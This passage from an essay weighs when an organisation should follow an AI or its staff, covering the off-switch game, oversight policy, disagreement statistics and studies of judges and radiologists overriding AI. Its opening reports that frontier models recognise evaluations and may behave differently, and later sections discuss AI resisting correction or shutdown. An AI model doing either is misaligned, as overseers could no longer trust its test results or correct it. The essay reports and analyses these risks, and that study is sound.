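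A system's test record is also weaker evidence if the system can recognise when it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness, and behave differently. The news site Forkast reports that the independent evaluator Apollo Research saw evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was set to reason at length. Apollo thought this undermined its own tests, according to Transformer, another news site. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, records more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

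A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and some of the test results were good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The card also warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and the later study of safety research supported that warning.

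Very little of this applies to a narrow system such as a classifier that labels X-rays. The classifier receives only an image, with no description of the project that might affect its performance, and an X-ray from a test set looks like any other X-ray. The underperformance study and the findings on test awareness therefore give a hospital little reason to distrust it.

The classifier can still have learned the wrong thing. Suppose the hospital that supplied its training images used a portable scanner for its sickest patients. A classifier that learned to recognise the portable scanner would score well there and badly at a hospital that scans everyone on the same machine. Testing on images from other hospitals would expose the fault. So would shadow running, in which the AI's decisions on real cases are recorded but not acted on. Shadow running is less conclusive for a model that may be able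 to detect that its decisions have no effect.

Many systems fall between Astra and the classifier. A language model that screens benefit claims does one narrow job, but the text it reads may reveal what the job is for and whether the claim is invented. The organisation should treat it as closer to Astra.

### Uncertainty about the AI's values

If nobody can be sure that an AI has the right goals, it seems safer for the AI to give way. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine would have a reason to do so. In their game, a human can switch off a robot whose goal is to do what is best for the human, but the robot is uncertain what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, *U*, may be positive or negative. It moves first and has three options.

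1. It can act without asking. The human gets *U*.
2. It can propose the action and wait. The human either lets it go ahead, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0.
3. It can switch itself off, which also yields 0.

Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human who always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore does best to wait, even though it estimates that the action is probably good, because the human will stop the action if it is bad.

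Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general for a human who always chooses correctly. Waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative. Its advantage over the next best option is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) }.

The first term is the expected benefit from good actions and the second is the expected harm from bad ones. In the example, these are 8 and 4, so waiting is worth 4 more than acting.

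The result weakens as the human becomes less reliable. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*. This is less than the 4 from acting at once when *e* exceeds one third. A more confident robot should tolerate fewer errors. If it puts the chance that the action is good at 98%, acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2*e*, so it should stop consulting a human who errs more than about 4% of the time. A robot that is certain of *U* has reason to wait only for a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern in a subtler model, in which people err less when more is at stake. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off.

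The game also gives the human an advantage. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit that the human knows the value of the action and the robot does not. In the dilemma, however, the organisation deployed the AI because the AI judges better than the human. Both can be true if the human and the AI are better judges of different things. An AI may know better than Mary's doctor which treatment will stop her cancer, while Mary knows better than either how much she minds losing both breasts. The off-switch argument therefore gives people a strong claim to the final say on what a decision should aim at, and a weaker claim on how to achieve it. That second claim is stronger when they have information the AI lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences could choose disastrously if it lacked a key fact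 that the person had.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) looks more closely at humans who make mistakes. In its model, a person gives the robot an order in each round, and the robot can obey or do something else. The robot does not know the person's preferences but can learn about them from the orders. The paper defines the robot's autonomy advantage as the value of what it does minus the value of following every order. A robot that always obeys therefore has an advantage of zero and can never do better than the person's own decisions.

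A robot that works out the person's preferences as well as the evidence allows, and acts on them, does at least as well on average as an obedient robot in every round. It does strictly better on average unless the person always gives the best order. The more mistakes the person makes, the larger this advantage is in the long run, but the longer it takes to appear, because mistaken orders are poor evidence of what the person wants.

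All of this assumes that the robot correctly models what the person might care about. If the model leaves something out, the robot obeys less than it should and may do worse than a robot that always obeys. In the hurricane case, for example, an AI that didn't know the National Hurricane Center wants steady forecasts would mistake the forecasters' gradual adjustments for errors. If the model includes irrelevant considerations, the robot obeys more and still does better than one that always obeys. Since designers will almost certainly get some of the model wrong, Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now and decide more for themselves as the models improve.

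Neither model helps with an AI that is confident and mistaken about its goals, because such an AI would see no reason to wait. Anthropic, which develops Claude, addresses that case in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. Training is imperfect, so a model may have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to find and correct them. Anthropic grants that Claude may be confident it is right, and may even be right. But the people overseeing Claude do not have its evidence and cannot yet verify its reasoning or motives, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust it on the evidence they do have. Claude may object openly or decline to take part, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist correction. Anthropic accepts that this will sometimes lead to a worse result than resistance would.

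This reasoning holds even if the human is not the better judge, because it depends only on the second premise of the dilemma, that nobody can verify the AI. A model with good values and a model with subtly bad ones might both report that they were sure, so people cannot tell from a model's confidence which kind they are dealing with.

But the argument supports a power to correct or stop the system much more strongly than it supports overriding a particular decision. A hospital could follow its diagnostic AI whenever a doctor disagreed and still keep full power to retrain it or switch it off. Overriding single diagnoses would lose accuracy each time the doctor was wrong, as Milli and colleagues describe. The hospital would still need the off switch to protect against an error in the AI's goals that affects every patient.

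### Reasons, and someone to answer for the decision

Someone who loses a court case or a benefit may want to know the reasons for the decision and to have somebody who must answer for it, even if the decision was correct. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls one version of this the Argument from Explanation. According to this argument, opaque machines should not replace human decision-makers because they cannot give people the explanation they are due. That explanation has to be aligned, which means that the stated reasons match how the decision-maker actually reached the decision, so a justification composed afterwards is not enough.

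Cox thinks that good human judges often fail this test too, because they are sometimes unsure what they ought to do even when they know all the facts. Philosophers call this normative uncertainty. A rational judge in this position considers how likely each view is to be right and how much would be at stake if it were. Cox's argument does not rely on the familiar complaint that the mind is itself a black box or that judges conceal their biases.

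Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that the law favours a landlord, but believes that wrongly evicting the tenant would be far worse than wrongly letting the tenant stay. The judge may reasonably rule for the tenant. If the written opinion then argues that the tenant's reading of the law is correct, it justifies the ruling without describing how the judge reached it. Cox concludes that the demand for aligned explanations, which both justify a decision and describe how it was reached, gives no reason to prefer even a well-behaved human judge to a machine.

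Her argument defeats the claim that humans meet this standard and machines do not, but not the more modest claim that human reasons are useful even when incomplete. An appeal court can test a judge's stated reasons whether or not they are complete. In Henderson, Hart could say what worried him about the fluids, and a physician who overheard could respond. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that people subject to automated decisions often receive no notice of them and have no real means to inspect or challenge them. Human reasons are useful in this way only when the decision is really the human's. An official who signs off an AI's decision and then writes a justification for it is explaining a decision the official did not make.

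Cox also undermines the opposing view, that people have a right only to the better decision, whoever makes it. Engineers usually have to fix a machine's objective in advance, which assumes that somebody knows what "better" means. Building in one answer ignores both the chance that it is wrong and how much harm would follow if it were. This bears on the first premise of the dilemma, because an AI that does better than staff does so by a particular measure. Few people would dispute that a sepsis system should reduce deaths. But people disagree about how many needless pretrial detentions are worth accepting to prevent one crime, and an AI can predict crime more accurately than judges without making better detention decisions.

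A claim to have a person answer for a decision is separate from a claim to be given reasons for it. Wood and Rebera want people in prominent positions around opaque systems partly because humans can bear moral responsibility and machines cannot. Santoro replies in a Modern War Institute essay that responsibility can extend to everyone involved. Armed forces already distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and they could apply the same distinctions to an engineer who ignored a known fault or a procurement officer who failed to investigate the product. Legal liability is a further question, but Santoro's reply does show that somebody can be answerable without a last-moment override, because an organisation can name a person to answer for the system's decisions without letting that person change each one.

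People should not be held responsible for decisions they had no real ability to judge. Green argues that requirements for human oversight often cause this, because they let vendors and public agencies blame an algorithm's failures on the junior staff who operate it.

### When the overseer is the justification

Green's larger objection applies to every argument for the human, because each assumes that a human with final authority will use it well. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and compared what they require of people with research on how people perform. He concludes that the vast majority of that research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies require.

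Green thinks ineffective human oversight does harm because it allows faulty algorithms to be used. The European Union's data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition in some circumstances if high-impact decisions get meaningful human review. Under rules like these, an algorithm becomes acceptable because a human is involved. If the human cannot correct its errors, the agency uses a faulty system that it might otherwise have had to reject, and the public has a false sense of security about it.

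Green wants algorithms scrutinized before governments use them. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, with evidence that any planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had approval. Green says governments should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, "even with human oversight". He does not conclude that governments should never use algorithms, or that they should let algorithms decide alone.

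This suggests a third option, which is not to deploy the AI. An organisation can check whether its case for the system would hold without the overseer. If it would, the human is an additional safeguard, and the organisation can tolerate some uncertainty about who should prevail in a disagreement. If it would not, the case depends on the overseer, and the organisation needs evidence that this person catches the errors it is worried about. That evidence will be hard to find when the AI is opaque and its decisions are hard to check, because the overseer is then in the position that Bainbridge called impossible.

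If an AI would decide 950 of 1,000 cases correctly and the staff decide 900, an organisation that doesn't deploy the AI accepts 50 more wrong decisions in every 1,000. That may be reasonable when the AI's mistakes would fall on one group of people or when nobody could reverse them. It is harder to defend if the only objection is that the AI is opaque, since the staff's 100 mistakes will also harm people. The organisation can sometimes avoid some of these extra mistakes by deploying the AI only for cases where its record alone would justify using it, and leaving the rest to its staff.

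## Calculating who is more likely to be right when they disagree

An organisation that knows how accurate its AI and its staff are can calculate how often each is right when they disagree. For example, when a radiologist and an AI both decide whether a scan shows a blood clot in the lungs, only two answers are possible, so if they disagree, exactly one of them is right.

Let pA be the probability that the AI is right and pH the probability that the radiologist is right. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. The radiologist must also decide before seeing the AI's answer. The AI alone is right with probability pA(1 − pH), and the radiologist alone is right with probability pH(1 − pA). Together these cover every disagreement, so

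P(AI right | disagreement) = pA(1 − pH) / [pA(1 − pH) + pH(1 − pA)].

If the AI is right 95% of the time and the radiologist 85%, only the AI is right in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of cases, and only the radiologist is right in 0.85 × 0.05 = 4.25%. They therefore disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the AI is right in 14.25/18.5, or 77%, of those. In 2,000 scans, they would disagree on 370, of which the AI would get 285 right and the radiologist 85.

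A disagreement is a reason to trust both the human and the AI less than usual. The AI is wrong on one scan in 20 overall but on nearly one in four of the disputed scans. When the two agree, they are right more than 99% of the time.

When there are more than two possible answers, the human and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. If the same AI and radiologist were choosing among many diagnoses, and never chose the same wrong one, the AI would be right in 74% of disagreements, the radiologist in 22% and neither in 4%.

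### Shared errors

People and AI systems often fail on the same cases, because some cases are hard for both. If their errors were independent, the AI and the radiologist would both be wrong on 0.75% of scans. Suppose they are both wrong on 3% instead. The AI's error rate is 5% and the radiologist's is 15%, so only the AI is wrong on 2% of scans and only the radiologist is wrong on 12%. They now disagree on only 14% of scans, and the AI is right in 12 out of every 14 disagreements, or about 86%.

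Correlated errors strengthen the case for whichever judge is more accurate. The AI's lead over the radiologist is ten percentage points in both calculations, because a shared error counts against both equally. But shared errors also reduce the number of disagreements, so the AI is right in a larger share of them. If the two never erred together, the AI would be right in 75% of disagreements, and if the radiologist was also wrong whenever the AI was, the AI would be right in all of them. An organisation that knows the two accuracies but not the correlation can therefore be sure that the AI is right in at least three-quarters of disagreements.

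Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. When both are wrong on 3% of scans, about 3.5% of their agreed answers are wrong, compared with 0.9% if their errors are independent.

The formula's predictions are close to observed results. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. People working without advice disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. The AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of all cases, and the reverse was true in 13%, so the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements. The AI's overall accuracy was 77%, which implies about 69% for the people. The formula uses those two accuracies to predict disagreement in 40% of cases, with the AI right in 60% of disagreements. Both differences are in the direction we would expect if people and the AI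 tend to make errors on the same cases.

Counts from seven studies, published in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), support the same conclusion. In each study, clinicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In all seven, the clinician and the AI were both wrong more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, although the excess was negligible in the smallest study (14 cases against an expected 13.6). In a study of heart traces, the AI was right in 68% of disagreements, while the formula predicts 62%.

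The largest of these studies asked 21 endoscopists to judge video clips of bowel lesions. They and the AI were both wrong in 1,371 of 10,580 judgements, about twice the 663 expected if their errors were independent. The endoscopists were more accurate than the AI (77% against 73%), so the shared errors raised the chance that the endoscopists were right when the two disagreed. That study used a real AI tool, but five of the seven studies simulated the AI, and the correlation in those five may partly reflect how the researchers designed the simulation.

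### Why the better judge should always win

It might seem fairer to give each judge some influence, in proportion to how good they are. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best way to do this in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). They considered any number of judges who vote independently on a yes-or-no question, where both answers are equally likely beforehand and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The rule most likely to give the right answer is a weighted vote in which a judge with accuracy *p* has the weight

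*w* = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

A judge's weight is the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. A judge who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and the weight grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, prove the same result and point out that each judge's weight depends only on that judge's accuracy.

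The AI in the example has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and the radiologist has a weight of ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. With only two voters, the one with the larger weight wins every disagreement, so the weighted vote always gives the AI's answer, even though the radiologist is right 85% of the time. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) confirms that the best rule for two judges is only as accurate as the better judge. Two radiologists of this ability, voting independently, would outweigh the AI if they agreed with each other.

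Correlated errors do not change this conclusion for two judges who are both better than chance, but they can have stranger effects with three or more. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which, so if all three agree, their answer must be wrong.

The result therefore supports deferring to the AI, but only under strict conditions. There is reason to side with the human only if one kind of mistake is worse than the other, one answer was more likely to begin with, the accuracy figures are wrong, or somebody knows something about the particular case.

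### Costs and base rates

Suppose the radiologist reports a clot and the AI clears the scan, and that missing a clot does ten times as much harm as treating a patient who has none. If the probability of a clot is *p*, the expected harm is 10*p* without treatment and 1 − *p* with it. Treatment is better whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%, even if the radiologist is probably wrong.

The probability of a clot depends on the base rate, the share of all scans that show one. If each judge is equally accurate on scans with and without clots, then out of 10,000 scans that show a clot, the radiologist will report it and the AI will miss it on 0.85 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 425.

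If the base rate is 50%, there are also 10,000 scans without a clot. The radiologist will raise a false alarm that the AI correctly rejects on 0.15 × 0.95 × 10,000 = 1,425 of these. The probability of a clot when they disagree in this way is therefore 425/(425 + 1,425), or 23%. The radiologist is probably wrong, but the hospital should still follow the radiologist because 23% is well above 9%.

If the base rate is 1%, there are 990,000 scans without a clot for every 10,000 with one, and the false alarms rise to 141,075. The probability of a clot is now about 0.3%, so the hospital should follow the AI unless a miss is more than about 330 times as harmful as a false alarm. The hospital should switch to following the human when the base rate is above about 25%.

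Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, put all of this into one rule. Count a vote for "clot" as positive and a vote against it as negative, add up the weighted votes, then add the logarithm of the prior odds and the logarithm of the cost ratio. A positive total means treat. At a 50% base rate the total is

1.73 − 2.94 + ln(1) + ln(10) = 1.09.

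At a 1% base rate, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the total falls to −3.50.

If instead the AI reports a clot and the radiologist sees none, the probability of a clot at a 1% base rate is only 3.3%, and the hospital should follow the radiologist. So at a 1% base rate the hospital should follow whichever of the two clears the scan, and at 50% whichever reports a clot. With these accuracies and costs, it should follow the AI in both kinds of disagreement only in a middle range of base rates.

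| Share of scans that show a clot | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Never treat |
| 0.1% to 2.9% | Treat only if both report a clot |
| 2.9% to 25% | Follow the AI |
| 25% to 91.5% | Treat if either reports a clot |
| Above 91.5% | Always treat |

Campagner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when considering only accuracy. When a disease is rare, requiring both the human and the AI to report it can be more accurate than relying on the human, because it prevents false alarms. Acting on a report from either one can be more accurate than relying on the AI when the disease is common.

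The 77% figure averages both kinds of disagreement. At a 1% base rate, the AI is right in 99.7% of the disagreements in which it clears the scan and 3.3% of those in which it reports a clot, so an organisation should do the calculation separately for each kind. The two kinds can also differ greatly in frequency. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that radiologists reading real scans for lung clots disagreed with 15.9% of the AI's positive readings and 2.8% of its negative ones. If a judge is better at detecting clots than at ruling them out, the calculation also needs a separate accuracy for each.

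### Hidden failures

The AI was 95% accurate on the cases used to test it. Suppose 5% of the hospital's scans are of a kind the tests did not include, the AI does no better than chance on them, and nobody can tell which scans they are. The classifier that had learned to recognise a portable scanner could fail in a similar way.

Of 20,000 scans, the AI works normally on 19,000. It disagrees with the radiologist on 3,515 of these and is right in about 2,708 of those disagreements, or 77%. On the other 1,000 scans, the AI fails and answers at random, so it disagrees with the radiologist half the time. It is right in 75 of those 500 disagreements. Including the failures lowers the share of disagreements in which the AI is right to 69%.

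A disagreement is also evidence that the AI has failed. The chance of failure is 5% for a random scan and about 12% (500/4,015) for a disputed one. This gives a radiologist some reason to suspect a failure, but the suspicion will usually be mistaken, since the AI is working normally in the other 88% of disagreements.

If a fault affects a whole run of cases, as one might after a hospital replaces its scanner, several disagreements in a row are stronger evidence of it than a single disagreement. Each disagreement multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.5/0.185, or 2.7, so three in a row raise its probability from 5% to about 51%.

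Following the AI remains the better general policy until hidden failures reduce its overall accuracy to the radiologist's 0.85. If these failures leave the AI guessing on a fraction *f* of all scans, its overall accuracy is 0.95(1 − *f*) + 0.5*f*, which falls to 0.85 when *f* is about 22%.

That is a high threshold, but two things can lower it. First, an AI that has learned the wrong thing may do worse than guess. If it is always wrong on the hidden cases, the break-even rate is 10.5%. Second, a smaller failure rate can matter when one kind of error is more harmful than the other. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, a 5% failure rate lowers the base rate at which the hospital should act on the radiologist's report alone from 25% to 18%. That would change the decision at a hospital where 20% of scans show a clot.

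### Confidence in a particular case

The radiologist example assumed the same accuracy on every scan, but both people and AI systems are more accurate on some kinds of cases than others. Overriding the AI improves accuracy only on the kinds of cases where the human is more accurate. For the dialysis patients in the earlier example, doctors were right 80% of the time and the AI 60%. If their errors are independent, the formula implies that the doctors are right in 73% of disagreements.

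A person's confidence can be accurate overall but too high for the cases where the AI disagrees. Suppose a radiologist says she is 90% sure about each of 100 scans and is right about 90 of them. Her confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often she is right. The AI agrees with her on 85 of the scans, and they are both right about 84 of those. She is right about only six of the 15 where it disagrees, so her chance of being right falls to 40% when the AI disagrees.

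Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a general result about fixed rules for turning the calibrated probabilities of two or more judges into a yes-or-no decision. Such rules include averaging the probabilities and following the most confident judge. Unless a rule essentially always follows the same judge, it will in some situations be less accurate than the worst judge alone. An organisation can still safely let one judge decide and the other correct only obvious errors, because a calibrated judge who is completely certain is always right. Meehl's broken leg comes close to that level of certainty, but 95% confidence is not enough.

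The theorem describes what can happen when nobody knows how the judges' answers relate to each other. It does not show that following the more confident judge usually fails. Peng and colleagues conclude that an organisation needs both judges' answers to the same cases, together with the outcomes, to learn when to trust each judge.

Campagner and colleagues give a test that can be applied to such data. If the AI is more accurate than the human overall, and the final decision always keeps an answer they agree on, the human and AI together are more accurate than the AI alone only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the four of their seven studies where the AI was more accurate, between 39% and 49% of overrides were right, and the final decisions were less accurate than the AI's own.

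In a study of bleeding risk, the clinicians had some skill in choosing when to override the AI. They were right in 32% of all their disagreements with it, and in 39% of those where they kept their own answer. That skill was not enough to make overriding the AI more accurate than accepting its answer.

An AI's confidence can be a poor guide to which cases people should decide. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with members of the public on questions that tested knowledge, reading and the detection of deception. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, compared with about 15% if their errors had been independent. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception tasks its confidence predicted whether it was right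 no better than chance. Sending questions to people on the basis of confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this study. Experts might have caught more of the model's errors, and a different model's confidence might have been a better guide to its accuracy.

### What opacity leaves to judgement

An organisation can estimate most of the numbers in these calculations without understanding how the AI works. It can use past cases with known correct answers to measure how accurate each judge is and how often the two err together, provided staff decided those cases without seeing the AI's answer. The same records show the base rate. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption behind the 1982 result, because the base rate is easy to estimate from data.

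These estimates are uncertain when there are few cases. An AI that is right on 380 of 400 test cases has a measured accuracy of 95%, but its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 93% to 97%. This uncertainty matters little if the AI leads the human by ten points, but it matters a lot if the lead is only two. Berend and Kontorovich note that when the accuracies are unknown, no single voting rule is best for every value they might have.

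Someone also has to judge how much worse one kind of error is than the other, whether or not the AI is opaque. Even if a hospital understood its AI perfectly, it would still have to decide how many needless treatments it would accept to avoid one missed clot.

Opacity interferes most with measuring the hidden failure rate, because nobody can search a neural network for gaps as an engineer could search written rules. Testing the network on more cases reveals failures on cases like those in the test, but the hidden failures occur on cases nobody thought to include. The hospital has to estimate their rate from indirect evidence, such as how similar systems have performed in new places and how much its own patients differ from those in the tests.

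A rough estimate may be enough, because the hospital only needs to know whether the AI's failure rate is above or below the break-even rate. For an AI that is 95% accurate when it works and guesses when it fails, the break-even rate is (0.95 − pH)/0.45, where pH is the staff's accuracy. If the staff are right 75% of the time, the AI would have to be guessing on more than 44% of cases before their decision should prevail. That threshold falls to 11% if they are right 90% of the time, and to 4% if they are right 93% of the time. An organisation whose staff are nearly as accurate as its AI can't settle who should prevail from the test results alone, because a small hidden failure rate would reverse the answer.

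## Measuring whether human overrides help

An organisation can find out whether its staff's overrides help by comparing its decisions with those the AI would have made alone. The two differ only where somebody overrode the AI, so the answer depends on how many overrides were right. The organisation has to plan for this count in advance, because some of the evidence cannot be recovered later.

### Recording the disagreements

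Shadow running is the safest way to start. Staff decide real cases as usual without seeing the AI's answers, and the organisation records both the answers and the staff decisions. These records provide the data needed to calculate whether staff or the AI is more likely to be right when they disagree. They can't show whether overrides help, because staff don't see the AI's answers and so can't override them.

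Once the AI's decisions take effect, staff should enter their own decision, then see the AI's answer and make a final decision. Without that first entry, the organisation cannot tell whether a person who agreed with the AI reached the same answer independently or deferred to it. If recording every case this way takes too long, a random sample is enough.

Suppose staff and an AI decide 10,000 yes-or-no cases and at first disagree on 1,000. The staff accept the AI's answer in 600 of these and override it in 400. The organisation needs outcomes only for those 400 to learn whether the overrides helped. If 180 overrides were right and 220 were wrong, the staff made 40 fewer correct decisions than they would have by accepting the AI's answer in all 400.

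Outcomes for the other 600 show how often the staff abandoned a correct answer. If their first answer was right in 120 of them, it was right in 20% of the disagreements where they deferred to the AI, compared with 45% of those where they overrode it. Like the clinicians in the bleeding-risk study, they had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong, but not enough for their overrides to improve on its decisions. A specialist who has to judge which answer was right should not know which one came from the AI.

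The total can also hide overrides worth keeping. Suppose that in 100 of the 400 overrides, staff cited a fact the AI had not received, and 80 of those overrides were right. Of the other 300, only 100 were right. The first group produced a net gain of 60 correct decisions, and the second a net loss of 100.

Judging whether one person's overrides help takes more cases than most organisations expect. Someone who is right in 12 of 20 overrides may seem to be good at them, but someone guessing would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. It takes roughly 200 overrides to reliably distinguish someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is guessing.

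### When nobody sees the outcome

Bail courts can only partly measure whether overrides help, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Courts do learn whether released defendants missed a hearing or were arrested again, so they can count the mistakes when judges release people against an algorithm's recommendation, but not when judges detain people against it. They can't simply assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score, because the judge may have had good reason to detain some and release others.

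Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this problem. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm gave each defendant points for factors such as age and criminal record, and recommended detention for the 16% or so with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

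The method has four steps.

1. **Hold the release rate fixed.** A judge may override the algorithm just because she is more lenient. To set this aside, the researchers compare a judge who releases 80% of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Whichever has the lower rate of misconduct among the people released is better at picking out risky defendants.
2. **Use the rota.** Judges work rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released everybody below a certain score, the results would show the misconduct rate for that whole group, including people whom other judges would have detained.
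3. **Extend the trend.** If no judge releases everybody, the researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, fit a line and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. For all defendants, this gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%.
4. **Repeat and compare.** They do the same for a range of risk scores, which shows how the algorithm would have performed at each judge's own release rate. They then estimate how many judges did better or worse, allowing for chance.

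On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues give the same two figures in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than chance, meaning they could have reduced misconduct by releasing the same share of defendants at random. That last estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

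Releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released but raised the number who misbehaved. About 15.9% of the defendants whom judges released went on to misbehave, compared with an estimated 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Of every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 830, of whom 132 misbehaved. If they had released all 1,000, about 147 would have misbehaved.

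The algorithm was transparent to the judges, who had training in its scoring and could look up every factor it used. They were therefore well placed to see what it left out, but most still did worse. With a more complex machine-learning model using the same information, the estimated share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and the two groups did not differ clearly in experience, politics, sex, race or legal training. The only characteristic that predicted performance was a past career in law enforcement. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

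Both groups also used the information in the algorithm's formula in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's habits from that information alone, and the two models would have produced almost identical misconduct rates. The better judges did better than the model of their own habits and the others did worse than theirs, so the difference between the groups seems to come from how they used private information.

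Most of this information was in a written report that included details the algorithm ignored, and the judges usually decided from it before the hearing. The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although these were weak predictors of risk. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. The better judges used more conditions such as drug treatment and supervision, while the weaker ones relied more on money bail.

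The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. Misconduct among released defendants did not fall noticeably after such events, so the extra caution seems to have prevented little misconduct.

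The findings about the better judges are less certain than the overall result. There were too few data to rank individual judges reliably, so the study counted a judge as better if the estimated probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Some judges in that group may not have beaten the algorithm. However, judges' performance was fairly consistent over time. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, the correlation between performance in the first and second halves of their cases was 0.64, after correcting for statistical noise. A court could therefore learn something useful from a judge's past overrides.

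This comparison assumes that bail's only goal is to release most people while keeping misconduct low. The law in this city supports that assumption, because it allows judges to consider a defendant's circumstances only as far as they bear on the risk of misconduct. A judge who released a risky defendant to keep a family together would therefore count as making a mistake. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weighted offences by their cost to society. At least 74% of judges also did worse than the algorithm in every group of defendants examined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. These checks make it unlikely that different priorities explain the result, but they don't show whether the law's goal is the right one.

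The method can work wherever cases reach staff roughly at random and everyone agrees on what counts as a good outcome. Many hospitals and benefit offices meet the first condition, but fewer meet the second. A bank can use a more direct method: grant a small random sample of the loans it would otherwise refuse and see who repays. A court can't reasonably run that experiment with defendants it believes to be dangerous.

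Findings about one city's judges may not hold in every court. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on risk assessment in criminal justice and find that studies comparing judges with algorithms have mixed results. They also find that judges often override algorithms, but that there is little evidence on when this improves decisions.

### Why seeing the AI's answer may not help

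Court records show how well judges did but not what each judge would have decided without the algorithm. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) could observe judgments both with and without AI because their experiment controlled what each person saw. They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, using 324 past cases from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

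Most participants read different patients under each condition. A group of 33 read every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. Another 35 read each X-ray without the AI and then with it, the order an organisation would use to record overrides. The results were similar across all three designs.

The AI, an academic model from 2019 that used only the image, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history, private information that the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

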